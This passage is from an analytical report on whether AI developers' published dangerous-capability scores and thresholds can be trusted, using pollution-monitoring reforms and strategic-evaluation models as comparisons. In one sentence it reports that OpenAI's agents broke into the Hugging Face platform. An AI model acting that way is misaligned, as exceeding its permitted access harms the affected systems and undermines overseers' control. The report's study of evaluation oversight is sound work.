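| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The seven missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn the conclusion. An outsider would need the last two to detect weak testing or a shifted threshold. Reed and colleagues suggest innocent reasons for the omissions, such as the risk of helping attackers or revealing commercial secrets. They recommend letting an independent party see the details and vouch for them.

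The review is limited because all three reviewers had helped write the STREAM standard, many of their judgements were subjective, and the reports came out before the standard existed. The reviewers did send their assessments to the companies and consider any objections. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report was probably worse.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's creators used a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a gain of 9 points that did not appear in the easier format. The creators recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose the easier one to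 hide the gain.

Human scores can also change how readers interpret a model's results. Reed and colleagues added expert results to Google DeepMind's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, the virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

### Changes to tests and thresholds

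Some tests no longer serve their purpose once models pass them. Anthropic used the average expert score of 22.1% as its threshold on the harder version of the virology test. Both Claude 4 models exceeded it, but so had the older Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. On a programming task, the threshold was success on more than 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded on 15 of 46 and Sonnet 4 on 8 of 29, so Anthropic stopped using the task as evidence that a model lacked the ability it tested.

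Anthropic is right that a high score on an easy test doesn't prove a model is dangerous, only that the test can no longer show it is safe. But if a low score counts as evidence of safety and a high score is treated as a reason to stop using the test, the test can never count against a model. Stein-Perlman also noticed an inconsistency. Anthropic had called its set of laboratory-skills questions saturated for Sonnet 3.7, then cited the Claude 4 models' failure to reach the threshold on those questions without mentioning the earlier saturation.

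Some safety assessments rely on judgement instead of a numerical threshold. Anthropic asked experts for a detailed assessment of Claude 4's biological risks "rather than a fixed threshold", and its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at any level. For a test of unusual biological knowledge, it said nobody knew where to set a passing score. It also did not rely on that test to rule out the next danger level, because "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds". Smooth progress therefore warrants caution even if every score is accurate.

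Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) see a drawback in so much discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. A change log would help outsiders judge whether such a change was a sensible correction or a retreat from the commitment. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

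Vague wording can also undermine criticism. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of ignoring its own threshold for AI autonomy, but later withdrew the accusation because the policy was ambiguous and did not really contain the commitment he thought it did.

The wording of a capability threshold can also change. In late 2025, according to TechInformed, OpenAI described High cyber capability as developing working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assisting complex and stealthy intrusions. In the GPT-5.3-Codex report, High meant removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model could fit one description and not the other. These may be two summaries of the same definition, and OpenAI does say that its measurement methods are changing quickly, but readers would find it hard to tell whether the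 threshold itself had changed.

Critics made a related charge against Anthropic when it released Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that the company had changed an earlier commitment. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken that commitment, since it was treating Opus 4 as if the model needed ASL-3 without having determined that it did.

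The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals continue. Transformer was more sceptical, titling its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, they could all lower their standards together.

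Such a change might make published test scores more accurate, even as the thresholds gave the public less protection. In the simple theory described earlier, how far a developer will shift a score grows with the square root of what it gains by doing so. If a company loses half as much by crossing a threshold, that distance shrinks by about 29%.

### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

In several of the decisions in the table, developers resolved a doubtful case against their own interest, which suggests that they do not always protect their releases. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without showing that the model needed it, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without what it called definitive evidence.

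These decisions are evidence against systematic understatement, but the incentives were mixed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards before any model needed them, so it had already done much of the work when it had to classify Opus 4. Its policy also required the safeguards in cases of doubt, so relaxing them would have required an argument that the model didn't need them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the tests supported activating ASL-3 at all, which is a different concern from Stein-Perlman's.

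OpenAI had likewise been preparing the public. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it predicted that its models would soon reach High. Labeling a model dangerous can also advertise its power. Fortune (2026) noted OpenAI's caution about GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. His post left out the uncertainty, which made the model sound more capable.

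Astra is a stronger case because OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that the model met its Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out that level. It defined Critical as creating working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

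The new label led OpenAI to slow the release and restrict access to the model's strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to choose the lower level.

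But choosing the lower level had also become riskier for OpenAI's reputation after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's stronger safeguards partly to that incident. Astra's abilities may also have been too obvious to deny. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes apply its most serious label, but reveals little about how it treats borderline results.

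Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2-Codex are more informative on that point, because the threshold was doubtful in both cases and each model ended up on the side convenient for its developer. Both companies gave plausible reasons, but outsiders lacked the information to check them.

### Why nobody can test these scores for bunching

The density test looks for an excess of results on one side of a threshold and needs many comparable scores. Leaving aside a varied set of coding tasks, seven of Anthropic's tests gave clear scores and limits for both Claude 4 models, for a total of 14 results. Some tests had both an upper and a lower limit, but whichever is used, exactly one result falls within 10% below its limit and one within 10% above. There is no sign of bunching, but two results near a limit could hardly show any.

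Combining results from different companies would add limited evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, of seven developers, had reported a trial of whether people do better on a dangerous task with a model's help. Companies can also run the same test differently. Four developers used some form of the virology test, but Anthropic required the model to select every correct answer, OpenAI (in its o3 report) and Google DeepMind required only one, and xAI left out the images.

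The scores are also scattered through long documents. Anthropic (2026) refers readers of its summary page to the full system card for capability results on Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Claude Opus 5.5. Tests change between releases too. OpenAI replaced or expanded its cyber tests in at least five reports between April 2025 and February 2026, so even one company's scores on a test with the same name can't always be compared over time.

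Most of these thresholds also have no published number that scores could cluster near, so any bias would be in how a developer's staff interpret the results. Researchers could look for it by giving independent experts the same results without the developer's conclusion and comparing their classifications with the developer's.

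## What happens to reported scores when checks are added

If a figure jumps when the people reporting it lose control over it, and what it measures has not changed, their control was affecting it. Central marking of New York's Regents exams allowed one such comparison. A larger one comes from China, where satellite data could confirm that air quality had not changed.

### Automated air monitors in China

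Chinese cities used to collect their own air-pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Most of the larger cities then automated their monitors in two waves, with deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014. The new system sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same.

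*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pollution readings just before and just after each city's data link went live. Actual pollution should not jump on that day, so a jump in the readings suggests that the reporting changed. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

An earlier version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), covers 654 stations in 123 cities and reports a jump of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, with a standard error of about 6. The 35% is relative to the average after automation. The rise was 41% relative to the average of about 84 micrograms that cities had reported beforehand.

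The researchers checked several other explanations:

- Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the weather or the US consulates' own monitors in five cities.
- Some cities chose their own date and might have picked a clean season to hide the change. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms.
- The new system required 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, but this alone could not produce the jump.

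Of 74 cities with unbroken data, 33 had a statistically significant increase in reported pollution, and in 12 of those the increase was above 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger increases. One station in Zhuzhou had reported about 11 micrograms with little variation, then began reporting several times as much, with wide swings. Readings at a station in Beijing barely changed.

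The study also measured variability directly, which few studies do. The standard deviation of daily readings within a month rose by about 42% after automation, so the old figures had varied too little. The average rose by almost the same proportion, and cutting every reading by 29% before automation would have produced both increases. The result therefore doesn't show that officials had evened out the bad days in particular.

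Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the air-quality limits after automation. Their results also suggest that underreporting had extended well beyond the days near the blue-sky limit, where earlier density tests had looked, so a test for bunching would probably have missed much of it.

### Why a hidden test can be noisier and still better

Automation removed discretion over reporting. An AI developer also decides what to train for, and honest reporting does not stop the developer from training only for what the test covers.

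*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then runs the test. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society but has tests for only some of them.

Suppose people need ten skills equally and a fixed, published test covers four. Training the other six doesn't raise the developer's score. If training one skill takes resources from another, a developer that cares only about its score will neglect those six. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed test with gaps can lead to this neglect, though it doesn't always, since a developer might train an untested skill because customers want it.

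Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random and keeps it secret until the model is finished. The developer does best by training for all the tasks it thinks might come up. If it believes any of the ten skills could appear, it will train all ten, even though the evaluator has no test for six of them.

This works only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. The loss to society is at most 4B × D, where B is the largest possible score difference between two models on any task. D is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the developer's beliefs to match each task's real importance. If the developer expects tests on only eight of the ten skills, D is 0.2 and the limit is 0.8B, which is a weak guarantee because no loss can exceed B anyway.

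A score from one task is also very noisy. If the evaluator averages k tasks from a large pool, and scores on individual tasks have variance s², the variance of the average is about s²/k. Using more tasks makes the score steadier, but the developer learns more from each round about what the evaluator tests. The table compares k = 4 with k = 25 when s is 20 points and 400 tasks matter to society.

| | 4 tasks per round | 25 tasks per round |
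|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 10 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the gap between two releases, on separate draws | 14.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Chance that a real gain of 5 points looks like a decline | 36% | 19% |
| Tasks shown to the developer over ten rounds, counting repeats | 40 | 250 |
| Rounds before the guarantee becomes empty | 33 | 5 |

The last row uses their limit on the loss after t rounds, 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. This limit assumes that the developer starts with correct beliefs and weights them as heavily as N observed tasks. Once the developer has seen more than N/3 tasks, the limit exceeds B and no longer guarantees anything.

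Scores from four hidden tasks would therefore be erratic and often appear to fall, but the test would give developers better reasons to train broadly. A fixed public test might produce steadier scores while giving developers less reason to train broadly, so choosing between the tests by the steadiness of their scores would favor the wrong one. The evaluator can recover some precision by running the old and new models on the same newly drawn tasks.

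The evaluator can also keep adding tasks to fill the gaps in its test. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro questions and eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator could test. Without new tasks, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when each round used more tasks. With new tasks, it rose at first and then fell. But filling gaps quickly is hard in practice. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

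They also suggest a formula for the best k, which minimises s²/k + k/(ρN + k), where ρ is the rate at which the evaluator corrects gaps. It isn't much help in choosing a number, because it adds a variance, which depends on the units of the scores, to a unitless proportion. With ρ = 0.1 and N = 400, the best k is about 1 if scores are written as fractions (s = 0.2), but as many tasks as possible if the same scores are written as percentages (s = 20). The evaluator still has to decide how much noise to accept in return for better incentives.

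### What each check can fix

Hidden tests deal with narrow training and memorisation. Other distortions need different checks, because a hidden test doesn't stop a developer from running it ten times and publishing the best result.

| Check | Distortion it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and analysis fixed in advance | Choosing the limit or scoring rule after seeing the result | A badly chosen limit is harder to correct | The developer tries the test before fixing the plan |
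| All runs published, with intervals | Best-of-k reporting; stopping at the first passing score | More data to publish; may expose questions and methods | A test that nobody ran leaves no record |
| Outside re-testing | Inflation and weak elicitation | Computing power, skilled staff and access to the model | The tester depends on the developer or uses a poor set-up |
| Hidden tests | Memorisation and narrow training | Noisier scores; outsiders can't inspect the questions | Questions leak, or contain errors that nobody outside can spot |
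| Audit trail for a leaderboard | Faulty or leaked questions | Expert time to review tasks | Readers keep quoting the headline score |

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11 hours to over 270, came from the same runs. Anyone who commits to a scoring rule beforehand can't pick among such results afterwards. But scores can bunch around a threshold fixed in advance, so this check works best with outside testing.

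In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would go further than the STREAM reporting checklist by having developers list and defend the assumptions behind a safety test. Examples are that testers brought out the model's full ability, or that a model that fails a simplified task would also fail the dangerous one. Outside experts would review the list, and development would stop if the defence was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. A strict version of the rule could therefore halt development of a model whose test results show no sign of danger, which would make the rule hard to get adopted.

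If developers have to publish every run, readers can take the average, and picking the best run no longer raises the reported score. Developers may still be tempted not to measure at all. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied a pollution monitor in Jersey City that took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A duty to publish every reading would not have helped, because the missing readings were never taken. AI developers could announce each test before running it, or run it on an outside server that logs every attempt.

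Outsiders can limit inflation by re-testing only a sample of scores. In the simple theory described earlier, a developer inflates its score by b/d, where b is the gain per point and d sets the penalty for exaggeration. If the penalty applies only when someone re-tests the model, and that happens with probability q, inflation becomes b/(qd). Suppose certain re-testing would hold inflation to 0.2 points. Re-testing one score in five would then allow 1 point, and one in twenty would allow 4. For this to work, the developer must not know in advance which scores the tester will choose.

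Test questions are harder to keep secret with commercial AI models than with school exams. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that a tester has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company could store it and later train on it. A question may therefore stay secret only until it is first used, unless the developer agrees not to keep it or the tester runs the model on machines separate from the developer's.

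Secrecy also requires trust in the test's owner, who may sell access or consulting to the companies being ranked. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, which is roughly how the SAT, the American college admissions test, works. Even if the questions stay secret, models can still reach a benchmark's ceiling as they improve.

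Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should be published without a record of how people checked it. The record would include the results of manual review, any requirements hidden in the grading, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on the cleaner part of the test.

Ganhotra's main case is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026 and suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public set were broken, and withdrew that recommendation too. By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, a model with no prior knowledge of the expected answers could hardly have scored above 70%. So either many of the broken tasks could still be passed, or models had memorised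 some of the expected answers. Ganhotra says OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

He wants the same record for developers' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private programming test and compared it only with its own previous model, which scored 68.5%. Nobody outside the company can check either figure.

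### When the evaluator depends on the developer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The going price was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial with all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half kept the old system. For the other half:

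1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. An independent agency re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system made these false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them. The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

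The plants in the new system also polluted less. Comparing only the reports is therefore misleading, because more honest auditors raise the reported figures while cleaner plants lower them. Duflo and colleagues used independent measurements to separate these two effects. Researchers would also need independent scores if developers changed their models because they expected an outside test.

But central payment may not be enough. After China automated its pollution monitors, cities still operated them, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors or stuffed gauze into them. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other contracts to the firm that monitored them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from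 a base of 12.5%. After a contract, pollution readings on the ground fell, but satellite readings did not. The researchers estimate that this cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned.

*Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Yang, 2026) offers more innocent explanations. A city might hire the firm because it already has staff there. Polluters might also have moved a few kilometres away from the monitors, which would lower the readings but hardly show up in satellite data with 10-kilometre resolution. These are reasonable doubts about the size of the effect, but Yang also describes a proven case in the city of Linfen, where tampering cut readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm.

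AI evaluators have similar ties to developers. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it paid for many of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. These ties don't show that any result was wrong, but an evaluator that needs early access to the next model could lose it by publishing an unwelcome score, even if it takes no money from the developer. Random assignment of evaluators would weaken this pressure, and so would a legal right of access. A ban on other business with developers might help too, but it could deter some of the few organisations that can test the most advanced AI models. Fisman and colleagues suspect that a similar ban in China would have put firms off bidding for the monitoring work.

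### Laws and pledges so far

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the right to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't establish whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California also has an auditor law.

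Two companies have also voluntarily promised to have embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see unpublished runs and weak elicitation, which outsiders with access only to the finished model cannot see, but they would depend on the company's cooperation every day.

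None of these measures appears to have produced a before-and-after comparison of scores yet. Such a comparison would be easier to make than the Chinese one, because a stored model doesn't change between tests and confirming this doesn't require satellite data. Evaluators could take scores that a developer published before the September pledges, when it had less reason to expect a check, and repeat the tests on the same model versions with the same set-up. The evaluators, rather than the developer, would have to choose which scores to retest. If honest repeat tests typically differ by 3 points, about 18 pairs of scores would give an 80% chance of detecting an average inflation of 2 points.
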